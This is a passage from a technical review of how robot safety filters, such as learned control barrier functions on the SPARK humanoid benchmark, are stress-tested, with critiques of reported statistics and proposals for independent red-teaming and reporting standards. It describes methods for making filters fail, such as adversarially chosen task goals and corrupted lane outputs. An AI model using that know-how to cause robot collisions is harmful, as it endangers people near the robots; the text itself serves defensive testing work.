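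Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the guarantee when only the learned obstacle detector fails, but the risk can rise if lane detection fails too. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault directly causes an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that an undetected obstacle causes one without a working safety layer, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults occur, the probability of an unsafe action is f₁ in the older design and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) in the new one. For example, with f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to 50.5%, although Bansal and colleagues describe the increase as marginal.

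The main tests use a driving simulator with stationary obstacles and no traffic. They make the learned system miss an obstacle under the assumption that its lane boundaries are correct. This excludes boundary errors, which the new connection makes more dangerous. The same neural network produces both outputs, so a single error could affect both. An adversary should therefore control the reported lane boundaries as well as the driving commands. The obvious first test is to make the learned system miss an obstacle and report boundaries that place the obstacle in the next lane, because the safety layer would then release the throttle instead of braking.

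## Benchmark and hardware tests of humanoid collision filters

A humanoid robot's filter has to keep the hands, elbows and torso clear of every obstacle at the same time. Two studies from 2026 tested such filters on SPARK, a shared benchmark for humanoid robots, and one of them reproduced its failures on a real robot. Engineers designed these filters' barriers by hand, as formulas based on the distances between the robot and the obstacles, so any conclusion about learned filters is an inference.

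The inference is strongest for causes of failure that do not depend on how the barrier was obtained. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) faced several of these in *FAITH*, where they trained a filter for the Unitree G1, the robot that SPARK uses. Because its motors are limited, the robot can be clear of a person but already unable to avoid a collision. After a hard push there may be no safe command, so the filter has to pick the least harmful one. The designer also has to choose how heavily training penalises unsafe commands. On a test problem much like the cart, FAITH stayed safe in every run with the standard penalty, but in only 0.01% of runs with a penalty a quarter as large.

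*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned barriers also need checking between the states sampled in training. However, a value function accounts for the future by definition, whereas the SPARK filters choose each command only for the present moment, so a good learned value function might avoid some of the dead ends described below.

In 4,096 simulated walks, FAITH kept the robot's whole body out of a protected area 99.95% of the time. When each run began with a push, it succeeded 85.45% of the time, compared with 84.52% for the best hand-designed barrier. A fall counted as safe if the robot landed outside the area. Zhang and colleagues did not search for the worst pushes, and they reported no failure statistics for their demonstrations on a real G1.

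### SPARK and its filters

Sun, Chen and colleagues built the benchmark at Carnegie Mellon University and describe it in *SPARK* (2025). The G1 humanoid has 29 joints, but their whole-body model has 20 degrees of freedom. Seventeen are in the arms and waist, and three move the base, which glides across the floor instead of walking. The model represents the robot's body parts as spheres. The obstacles in the benchmark tasks are 10 or 50 floating spheres, either still or moving. The robot has to bring its hands, and in some tasks its base, to target positions without touching anything.

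In SPARK's simplest models, a joint reaches any commanded velocity instantly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real motors lag, which can affect safety. Sun and colleagues also do not separate collisions that no filter could have prevented from those that a better filter would have avoided. Chou and colleagues made this distinction in their tests of cruise control.

### More obstacles

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) replicated one SPARK task with static obstacles, then ran it with 5, 15 and 30 obstacles. The table gives the number of simulation steps during which some part of the robot overlapped an obstacle. As before, the barrier h is negative when the robot is too close to an obstacle.

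| Filter | How it responds | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function (CBF) | Always limits how fast h may fall | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | Pushes the robot's nearest point away from the obstacle | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | Corrects only for the most dangerous pair of body part and obstacle | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel Safe Set (SSS) | Once h is negative, makes it rise faster the lower it is | 0 | 164 | 136 |
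| Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) | Once h is negative, makes it rise at a fixed rate | 166 | 314 | 294 |

The ranking changed with the number of obstacles. The CBF was best with 15, but sliding mode, which had been third, was best with 30. The potential field fell from a perfect score to the worst in the table. Tests with only five obstacles gave no reason to prefer any one of the first four filters over the others.

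Some of these changes may be due to chance. A single long contact can add more collision steps than several short ones, so the difference between 96 and 106 means little. Three filters also had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests the obstacles' positions mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues used three random seeds for their baseline runs but don't report how many they used for the crowding test. A run could take several hours, which limited how many they could do.

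In the original benchmark, Sun and colleagues measured how often the robot reached its goals without a collision. When they raised the number of static obstacles from 10 to 50, the potential field's success rate fell from 95% to 57% and sliding mode's from 97% to 63%, while the other three filters still succeeded in 93% of cases. Both studies found that the potential field performs poorly among many obstacles, but their results for sliding mode conflict. Their robot models and measures differ, so neither result refutes the other.

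In the baseline runs, the potential field had the most collision steps but brought the hands closest to their targets, which suggested a trade-off between safety and performance. In the crowding test, its collisions did not come with better performance, and it ended furthest from its targets at all three densities.

Despite the study's title, Ghosh and colleagues varied conditions but did not search for failures. They did not optimise the obstacles' positions to do the most harm, so the four zeros for five obstacles do not show that five obstacles are harmless. In separate runs, they added noise and delay to the measured distances, and the effects differed between filters. Some runs also printed repeated messages that the optimiser had found no solution. The researchers did not count these messages, so the table does not show how many collisions happened because no command met the constraints.

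### Retreating too slowly or too fast

The October 2026 study by Bao and colleagues traces failures to the rate at which a filter makes the robot retreat from danger. The robot does not get away in time if the required rate is too low, but if it is too high, the motors cannot deliver it and the optimiser has no solution.

The cart example shows how the two problems are connected. Suppose the cart's barrier is h = d − v, which requires the gap d to be at least the distance the cart travels in one second at speed v. Its filter is the Safe Set Algorithm, which requires h to increase at a rate of at least η whenever h is negative. If the cart brakes at b, h changes at the rate b − v, so the filter then requires braking of at least v + η. A box now slides into the cart's path and leaves a gap of 2 m.

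| Required rate η | Cart at 3 m/s | Cart at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hits the box at 0.9 m/s | Hits the box at 1.9 m/s |
| 1 | Avoids the box | Hits the box at 1.2 m/s |
| 3 | No allowed command | No allowed command |

At 3 m/s, any η between about 0.5 and 2 prevents the crash. At 4 m/s, the cart can stop in time only if η is at least 1.6, but any η above 1 requires more than the available 5 m/s² of braking. No η therefore works at this speed, although full braking from the start would stop the cart in 1.6 m.

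In the four successful calculations that do not end with a missing command, h rises as the filter requires, but three end in a crash. The filter controls a combination of gap and speed, which can improve while the gap keeps shrinking.

How fast a humanoid can retreat from an obstacle also depends on its posture. The same motors may pull a hand away quickly in one pose and slowly in another. In one case simulated by Bao and colleagues, the robot's arm hit an obstacle because η was too low for the arm's speed. Raising η prevented the failure, but raising it further brought the failure back. With η at 20, the part of the arm nearest to the obstacle changed during the motion, for example from the wrist to the elbow. Some of these parts could not retreat at the required rate, so the filter found no solution. Only a narrow range of η worked, and they report that this range differs between tasks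 and obstacles.

Sun and colleagues found that the best settings varied widely across SPARK's eight tasks. The best η for the Safe Set Algorithm ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and the best value for the constant that multiplies h in the CBF ranged from 0.5 to 100. In the whole-body task with ten obstacles, the best value for this constant was 80 when the obstacles stood still and 3 when they moved. Their benchmark scores use the best setting for each task, so they are more favourable than the scores of a robot that had to do many jobs with a single setting.

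When no command satisfies every constraint, some filters allow a violation but penalize it. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) proposes a filter that first finds the smallest violation that makes the constraints compatible, then finds the command closest to the nominal one within the relaxed constraints. Such a filter always returns a command, but it may not be safe. FAITH's penalty has a similar role, and it adds a weight that can be set incorrectly.

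Bao and colleagues go further and argue that an adversary can always defeat a filter that uses only the current state without considering future feasibility. This claim is too strong if it includes filters whose barriers were designed around the motors' limits. The cart's exact barrier, d − v²/10, uses only the current state but avoids this problem because the formula already accounts for future feasibility. Learned filters are meant to do the same for machines without such a formula, so a tester should check whether the training succeeded rather than assume that they share the hand-designed filters' weakness.

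### A search over ordinary task goals

An adversary can choose the robot's tasks, as well as its nominal commands or the forces on it. Bao and colleagues searched for an intermediate goal, such as a point for the hand to reach, that makes the robot fail a task it can otherwise complete. The robot must still reach the intermediate goal safely. The attack works without tampering with the software or sensors because the intermediate goal leaves the robot in a different posture, so it approaches the next target along a different path or at a different speed.

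The tests covered seven filters: the CBF, Safe Set and Sublevel Safe Set filters, a relaxed version of each, and the filter that finds the smallest violation. In the first experiment, a single obstacle stood near the simulated robot. The search chose the obstacle's position and the intermediate goal, and it found a failure for each filter. This proves that the failures exist, but they are easier to find when the search can place the obstacle than in a room where the furniture is already in place.

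The published clearances are also hard to interpret. The table gives them in centimetres, which would mean that the robot passed within 3 mm of the obstacle during each original task, so even the successful runs were near misses. However, SPARK appears to measure distances in metres. If the table's values are actually in metres, the clearances were between 2 and 27 cm, which would be much stronger evidence that the original tasks were safe.

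In the second experiment, Bao and colleagues kept the benchmark's obstacle positions and compared random goals with a search guided by the cross-entropy method. Each search had 125 trials per scenario.

| Search | Scenarios with a failure | Failures found | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 of 40 | 1,760 | 35.2% |
| Random, starting near obstacles | 40 of 40 | 1,751 | 35.0% |
| Guided | 40 of 40 | 3,277 | 65.5% |
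| Guided, starting near obstacles | 38 of 40 | 3,006 | 60.1% |

The paper is inconsistent on two of these figures. The text describes 35 scenarios, five for each of seven filters, but the table lists 40. The table's percentages fit 40 scenarios, which at 125 trials each make 5,000 trials, and the random search's 1,760 failures are 35.2% of that total. With 35 scenarios, the robot would have failed in 40.2% of the random search's trials and 74.9% of the guided search's. Forty scenarios would be five for each of eight filters, but the paper names only seven. The abstract also reports three times as many failures for the guided search as for the baseline, while the body gives 1.86 times, which matches the table.

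The failures include runs in which the robot got stuck and ran out of time, though its filter may have worked correctly in those runs. The total is therefore not a collision count, and the paper does not give one separately.

Even with the lower ratio, guided search clearly found more failures than random search. But random search also found at least one in every scenario, so a tester who only wanted to know whether these scenarios could fail did not need guidance. The value of guidance would be easier to judge in scenarios where failing goals are rare. If only 1% of goals led to failure, 125 random trials would miss them all more than a quarter of the time. The guided search may also have found many versions of the same failure. In one illustrated scenario, it quickly converged on the region between two obstacles and found 21 failing goals there.

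### Why the hit rates are not failure rates in use

Bao and colleagues included a scenario in the second experiment only if they had already found an intermediate goal that reliably made the robot fail. The 35.2% is therefore the share of random goals that cause failure in scenarios known to be vulnerable. Estimating the rate across all scenarios would also require the share of scenarios that are vulnerable, which the paper does not report. The overall rate would be about 3.5% if one scenario in ten is vulnerable, or about 0.035% if one in a thousand is.

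Even these figures would apply to goals drawn uniformly from a region of space, not to the objects people ask robots to reach for, such as cups and door handles. Bao and colleagues state that they do not know how common the problem is and that many scenarios have no goal that triggers it. They add that the tested filters are still undergoing industry validation and are not part of the default configuration of humanoids on sale.

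In the vulnerable scenarios, more than a third of randomly chosen goals caused a failure. Bao and colleagues present the problem as a security risk and assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the filter, its settings and the positions of the obstacles. But someone with no knowledge of the filter and no bad intentions could cause the same failure by making two reasonable requests in an unlucky order. The robot's developers could miss it if they test each task separately from a standard starting pose.

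One proposed remedy is to stop new requests from interrupting scheduled tasks. This would make the robot less flexible, and the original schedule could still put tasks in an unlucky order. Another proposed remedy is to halt the robot on contact, but a humanoid that stops abruptly may fall over.

### From simulation to the real robot

For the hardware test, Bao and colleagues randomly picked one failing scenario for each filter and recreated it with a real G1. They chose only from upper-body tasks with a static obstacle, because several moving obstacles are hard to reproduce exactly and a collision could ruin a robot that costs about $50,000. All seven failures recurred. In the case they describe in detail, the arm passed the obstacle safely during the original task but hit it after the intermediate goal.

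The comparison with and without the intermediate goal is well designed because the robot, the obstacle and the final target stayed the same. A badly placed obstacle or a weak motor is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The result also rules out SPARK's simplified physics as the only cause of these failures. But seven chosen scenarios cannot provide a failure rate, and the study leaves out the perception software that a working robot would use to locate obstacles.

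The test also shows only that failures found in simulation can recur on the robot. Apart from the original tasks, it does not check whether runs that pass in simulation also pass on the robot. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured how well both failures and passes transferred. They used a small wheeled rover that has no safety filter and steers with a neural network based on camera images. They altered the images in 60 ways, simulated each alteration twice and compared the results with the real rover's.

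| Simulated result | Rover left the track | Rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Failures in simulation were a reliable warning, since 95% of them recurred on the rover. The rover also failed in 47% of the cases that passed in simulation, so a simulated pass was barely informative. Sohail and colleagues chose a different track for the rover to see whether the failures would carry over. Its bends were tighter than those in simulation, which probably accounts for some of the missed failures. Among alterations that caused failures in both settings, those that caused failure sooner in simulation also tended to do so on the rover.

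Transfer was weaker in an earlier test with a full-size autonomous car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), two scenarios that had failed in simulation led to safety violations in five of eight runs on a test track, including one collision. Results also varied widely between runs of the same scenario, with the smallest distance in one scenario ranging from 3 m to 14 m. Running each scenario only once, on a humanoid or a car, can therefore miss a failure that the next run would show.

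Hardware can do worse than the simulation predicts, as it did with the robots of Dawson and colleagues and of Jäger and colleagues. Testers who run a learned filter on hardware should therefore replay the failures that the search found and also some of the runs that passed in simulation, especially those with little clearance.

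## How safety claims are reported and independently tested

Developers of learned filters use words such as "certified", "provable" and "verified" for evidence of very different strength. In the strongest cases, a proof covers the trained network itself. Kranzlmüller and colleagues, for example, stop training only once the loss proves that the barrier is valid. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, describes another method, called VerSAILLE. Engineers first prove that a range of control decisions is safe, then use a network verifier to show that the trained controller always stays within that range. The safety guarantee then applies to the network, with no time limit.

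"Provable" can also refer to an ideal filter that the experiment only approximates. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests two filters on simulated driving tasks. One relies on a learned value function and has no formal guarantee. The other simulates the backup manoeuvre and passes commands only while the backup can bring the car safely to a stop. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so the second filter is provably valid. The car had no violations with this filter.

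*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* relies on a similar prediction. Its filter checks that the learned backup leads to a small region where a proven controller takes over, so the backup itself needs no proof. The paper reports 100% safety for a lane-keeping vehicle and a quadrotor with ten state variables. Its theorem assumes an exact model and a check at every moment of the predicted recovery, but the program checks only a finite number of moments.

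Papers use "verification" most loosely when they mean sampling. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, measure the share of sampled states where a learned barrier meets its conditions, and then run 100 trials with it. Their theorem requires the learned value to be close to the exact one at every state, and sampling cannot establish this.

In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) prove forward invariance for a drone that avoids obstacles using laser scans. The proof assumes that the learned network is a valid barrier for every possible scan. When they checked the network on new data, it classified 0.08% of the unsafe states as safe, so the assumption is false for the network they flew. A second condition, on the barrier's rate of change, failed at 1.1% of states. This is weaker evidence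 against the assumption because they tested only the command from a learned controller, and another command might have met the condition.

A filter can also have a guarantee even if the controller it supervises has none. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) put a hand-designed filter around a deliberately undertrained driving policy and claim formal guarantees against leaving the road. Their constraint includes a term for the error caused by acting only at intervals, but they set that term to roughly zero. They also let the 16 cm simulated car brake at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity, which probably makes it much easier for the filter to find a safe command.

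### Claims and the tests behind them

The table compares these two filters with three others. In every row, the researchers who built or trained the filter also ran the test. Except in the last row, the last column gives the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence.

| Filter | Claim | Does a proof cover the deployed filter? | Simulated trials | Starts and disturbances | Upper bound on failure rate |
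|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, Oh and colleagues | 100% safe | No, only the exact value function | 50 | Pushes from the adversary that the filter consults | 5.8% |
| Humanoid (FAITH), Zhang and colleagues | 99.95% safe | No | 4,096 | Robot starts at rest outside the protected areas, no pushes | 0.15% |
| Drone, Harms and colleagues | Guaranteed forward invariance | Only if the learned barrier is valid | 1,000 per setting | Random pillars, constant acceleration towards them | 0.8% to 6.3% |
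| Model car, Xu and colleagues | Formal guarantees | Only if the neglected error is harmless and a safe command exists | 20 | Random paths, positions and speeds, no other traffic | 14% |
| Racing car, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* | Certified safe set | No, the certificate is statistical | 1,000,000 | Uniformly random starts, two seconds per run | 1% |

In the last row, the researchers chose the 1% limit in advance and shrank the safe set until the learned filter met it, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. "Certified" here means that at most 1% of the states in the set are unsafe over two seconds, so a million runs could include 9,000 failures and still meet this standard.

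Some developers state these limits plainly. Zhang and colleagues write that their theorem does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* tests the barrier condition without proving it. The paper reports that the barrier value briefly became negative on the real robot, and that an extra safety margin prevented a collision.

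### The statistics of finding no failure

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

Ten clean runs therefore leave room for a failure rate of up to 26%, 100 for 3% and 1,000 for 0.3%. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about three million clean runs. If k runs fail, the bound is the p that solves

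Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The bound is about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two.

These numbers make small differences between filters hard to interpret. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* reports that a filter trained with the paper's smoothness penalty was safe in all 100 simulated runs, while one trained without it was safe in 97 of 100. If both filters were equally safe, all three failures would occur in the second filter's runs about 12% of the time.

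The formula applies only to independent trials, and consecutive time steps in a run are not independent. The 20 runs by Xu and colleagues contain 12,000 time steps, and treating each step as a trial would give a bound of 0.025% instead of 14%. The car restarts on a new random path whenever it completes one, so the right number of trials is probably somewhat above 20, but it is far below 12,000.

A bound also applies to a single trained network, and retraining produces a different one. In the racing study, one type of learned filter had an average safety rate of 98.8% over 100 trials per network, with a standard deviation of 2.68 percentage points. These figures are consistent with five networks, four with no collisions and one with six. If so, a developer who trained only one network would have had a four in five chance of reporting 100% safety.

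Choosing the best result after the test has a similar effect. If 20 filters each fail 3% of the time, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will pass 100 trials without a failure. In their smaller experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using one set of runs to pick the safest version of each network and another to report its results.

As with conformal prediction, even a correct bound covers only the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose the cart brakes too late only when it approaches the wall at a speed between 9.000 and 9.001 m/s. If a tester draws speeds evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, one run in 10,000 fails on average. A thousand random runs will probably all pass, and the resulting bound of 0.3% on the failure rate will be true, but an adversary who can set the speed can crash the cart every time.

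The bound limits how often an adversary can cause failures if its choices stay close to the test distribution. If the adversary can make no input more than ten times as likely as in the test, the failure rate is at most ten times the bound, or 3% in this example. If the adversary can choose inputs freely, no such limit applies, however many random runs the tester adds.

### Candidate rules for reporting

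Developers should state their assumptions before testing begins. Otherwise, they can dismiss any crash by saying the disturbance was too strong, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have set the same limit beforehand. The stated assumptions should include the limits on disturbances, the sensor errors and the reaction time. For learned checks, *Physical AI* also calls for evidence of calibration, coverage and timing. Listing assumptions takes little work, but it gives developers an incentive to choose easy conditions, such as the dry floor in the warehouse example.

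The main test should use a fresh adversary against a frozen filter. In the quadruped study, a trained adversary found falls that every standard test had missed. The filter should stay frozen because any repair can introduce a new fault. Testing this way takes substantial resources, since each update requires another round of training adversaries. The result also depends on the tester's skill.

A "frozen" filter should include the code that runs on the robot. In *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation*, Kamaldar (2026) points out that when a processor approximates the barrier's gradient, it enforces a slightly different constraint from the one researchers analysed. Kamaldar's compiler converts a trained barrier into C++ code whose derivatives are exact apart from rounding. The compiler does not certify the barrier, so a tester still has to check both the network and the code.

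If a search finds no failure, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many simulations the search was allowed to run. Comparing it with random search shows whether it did better than guessing. The falsification competition that Khandait and colleagues describe already includes a simulation budget and a random baseline. Its rules prohibit teams from building knowledge of the solution into their settings, but the participants agreed to judge this by common sense. Testers should also report the computing time between simulations and the hours engineers spend on tuning, because a simulation count includes neither.

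Publishing the exact inputs behind each failure lets others replay it, and lets developers check that a later version has fixed it. Khandait and colleagues want validation by an independent checker to become standard in the field. That requires maintaining old simulators and storing network weights. If the filter is already in use, publishing also creates a security risk, because a replayable failure is a set of instructions for causing a crash. Testers could tell the developer first and publish after a fixed delay, as security researchers do with software flaws.

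Unsuccessful searches should also be published. Readers will overestimate how easily a filter breaks if ten teams attack it and only the one that succeeds writes a paper, and they will underestimate it if developers publish only the attacks that their filters survived. A null result may reflect a poor search, so the tester should also report whether the search found a planted fault.

Independent testing reduces the influence of developers' incentives and of errors shared between training and testing. A developer who wants to publish has little reason to keep attacking a filter after 50 trials without a failure, and may train and test it in the same flawed simulator. Harms and colleagues did have a human operator try to steer their drone into trees in a forest, and the filter prevented a collision, but they describe only a short sequence and do not report the number of attempts. An outsider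 might try attacks that the developers would not think of, but would first need time to learn how the system works.

### The comparison with image classifiers

Research on image classifiers is the main precedent for distrusting developers' own tests. Attackers can make these classifiers misidentify a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, and many papers have proposed defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference, and broke six completely and one partially. Several of these defences had made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier robust. The successful attacks were adaptive, meaning the attackers designed each one for a particular defence.

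Defences continued to fail even after developers were told to test them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. This is a strong argument for independent testers, since the developers knew the right method and still missed the attacks.

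Safety filters can mislead an attacker in a similar way, through the vanishing gradients and flat robustness scores described earlier. The tester can apply a similar remedy by designing a score around the filter, such as the amount of braking left.

A certificate can also cover the wrong property. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested three types of brain-signal classifier that passed a check on how strongly their output responds to small input changes. A bounded attack still cut their accuracy by 25.7%. The cart with the projecting pole had the same problem.

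The analogy between attacking a safety filter and attacking an image classifier has important limits. An attacker of an image classifier can usually change every pixel and needs only one wrong answer, whereas an attacker of a robot has to act through wind, pushes or other agents, and the filter can correct the robot's course at the next step. Every picture in a standard test has a correct label that a better classifier could have given, but some crashes are unavoidable for any filter. Physical systems also have simple safe actions, such as stopping, which can support a proof of safety even when the network is large.

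The high rate of broken image defences is therefore a poor estimate of how many learned filters would break. A better estimate would come from a similar study in which one team attacks a batch of published filters with adaptive methods, but no such study seems to exist yet. Image researchers could do their studies easily because they shared datasets and could run each model in a fraction of a second. Filter researchers would also need each system's simulator and nominal controller.

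### Independent tests and official standards

Red-teaming, in which a separate group tries to make a system fail, is still rare for robot safety filters. One of the closest examples is the SPARK replication by Ghosh and colleagues, who work at a different university from the benchmark's developers. However, it covered only hand-designed filters. The falsification competition has neutral rules, but it compares search tools on fixed systems. In a competition for filters, developers would instead submit frozen filters and the organisers would supply the attackers.

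Aviation and automotive standards require independent checks more often than adversarial search. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and developers must meet 30 of them with independence. This usually means someone other than the author does the checking, though both may work for the same company. ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronics in cars, is stricter in one respect, because at its highest safety level the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also calls for an independent assessment of the developer's safety argument.

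UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closer to the rules proposed above. The manufacturer first declares the limits of the system. A technical service, which tests vehicles for the approval authority, then chooses combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacle position, including some in which a collision should be avoidable and some in which it should be unavoidable. This fixes the assumptions before the test and prevents the developer from choosing the scenarios. The regulation does not require the service to train an adversary, and the number of physical tests is small compared with the number of trials in a simulated search.

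ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a sensor misreads an unusual scene. Under the standard, developers should reduce the number of dangerous scenarios they do not yet know about. Falsification is well suited to this task, but the standard does not prescribe a method.

### Objections from developers

Developers have good reason to resist some of these demands, because an outside tester may need the network weights, the simulator and the nominal controller, which a company may regard as trade secrets. Testers can do much of the work without the weights, as the tests of ACAS X showed, but black-box access rules out gradient attacks on the real filter and makes failures harder to diagnose. A developer could share the weights with a few testers under a confidentiality agreement, although other researchers then could not repeat all of their work.

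The time that testing takes is a more serious obstacle for small laboratories. Long runs already limited the SPARK replication, and training several adversaries against every version of a filter would take far longer. A reasonable compromise is to require every paper to follow the rules that take little effort, such as stating assumptions and budgets, and to reserve independent attacks for filters that are about to be used to protect people.

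On hardware, a successful attack may destroy the robot or injure someone nearby. Few laboratories could run the thousand tests ending in falls or near-falls that a tight bound might require. Independent testers can search for attacks in simulation and replay a small sample of them on the robot, with soft obstacles and a harness. However, these precautions change the test, since a harness also limits how the robot can move.

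Developers can reasonably object that an adversary is unrealistic when the tester ignores the filter's stated limits. A headline about a "broken" filter may omit that the disturbance was ten times the specified maximum. Developers can also object that a trained adversary may exploit errors in the simulator's physics. Both problems are reasons to publish the disturbance with each failure and give the developer a right to reply, so that readers can see whether the attack stayed within the assumptions.

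Independent testing can put open developers at a disadvantage. Ghosh and colleagues could re-run the SPARK filters because the code was public, but if a company publishes only a video of its robot, outsiders can't run such tests and so have no failures to report. Secrecy would no longer give developers this advantage if buyers and regulators treated untested claims as unsupported, rather than as if they had passed.
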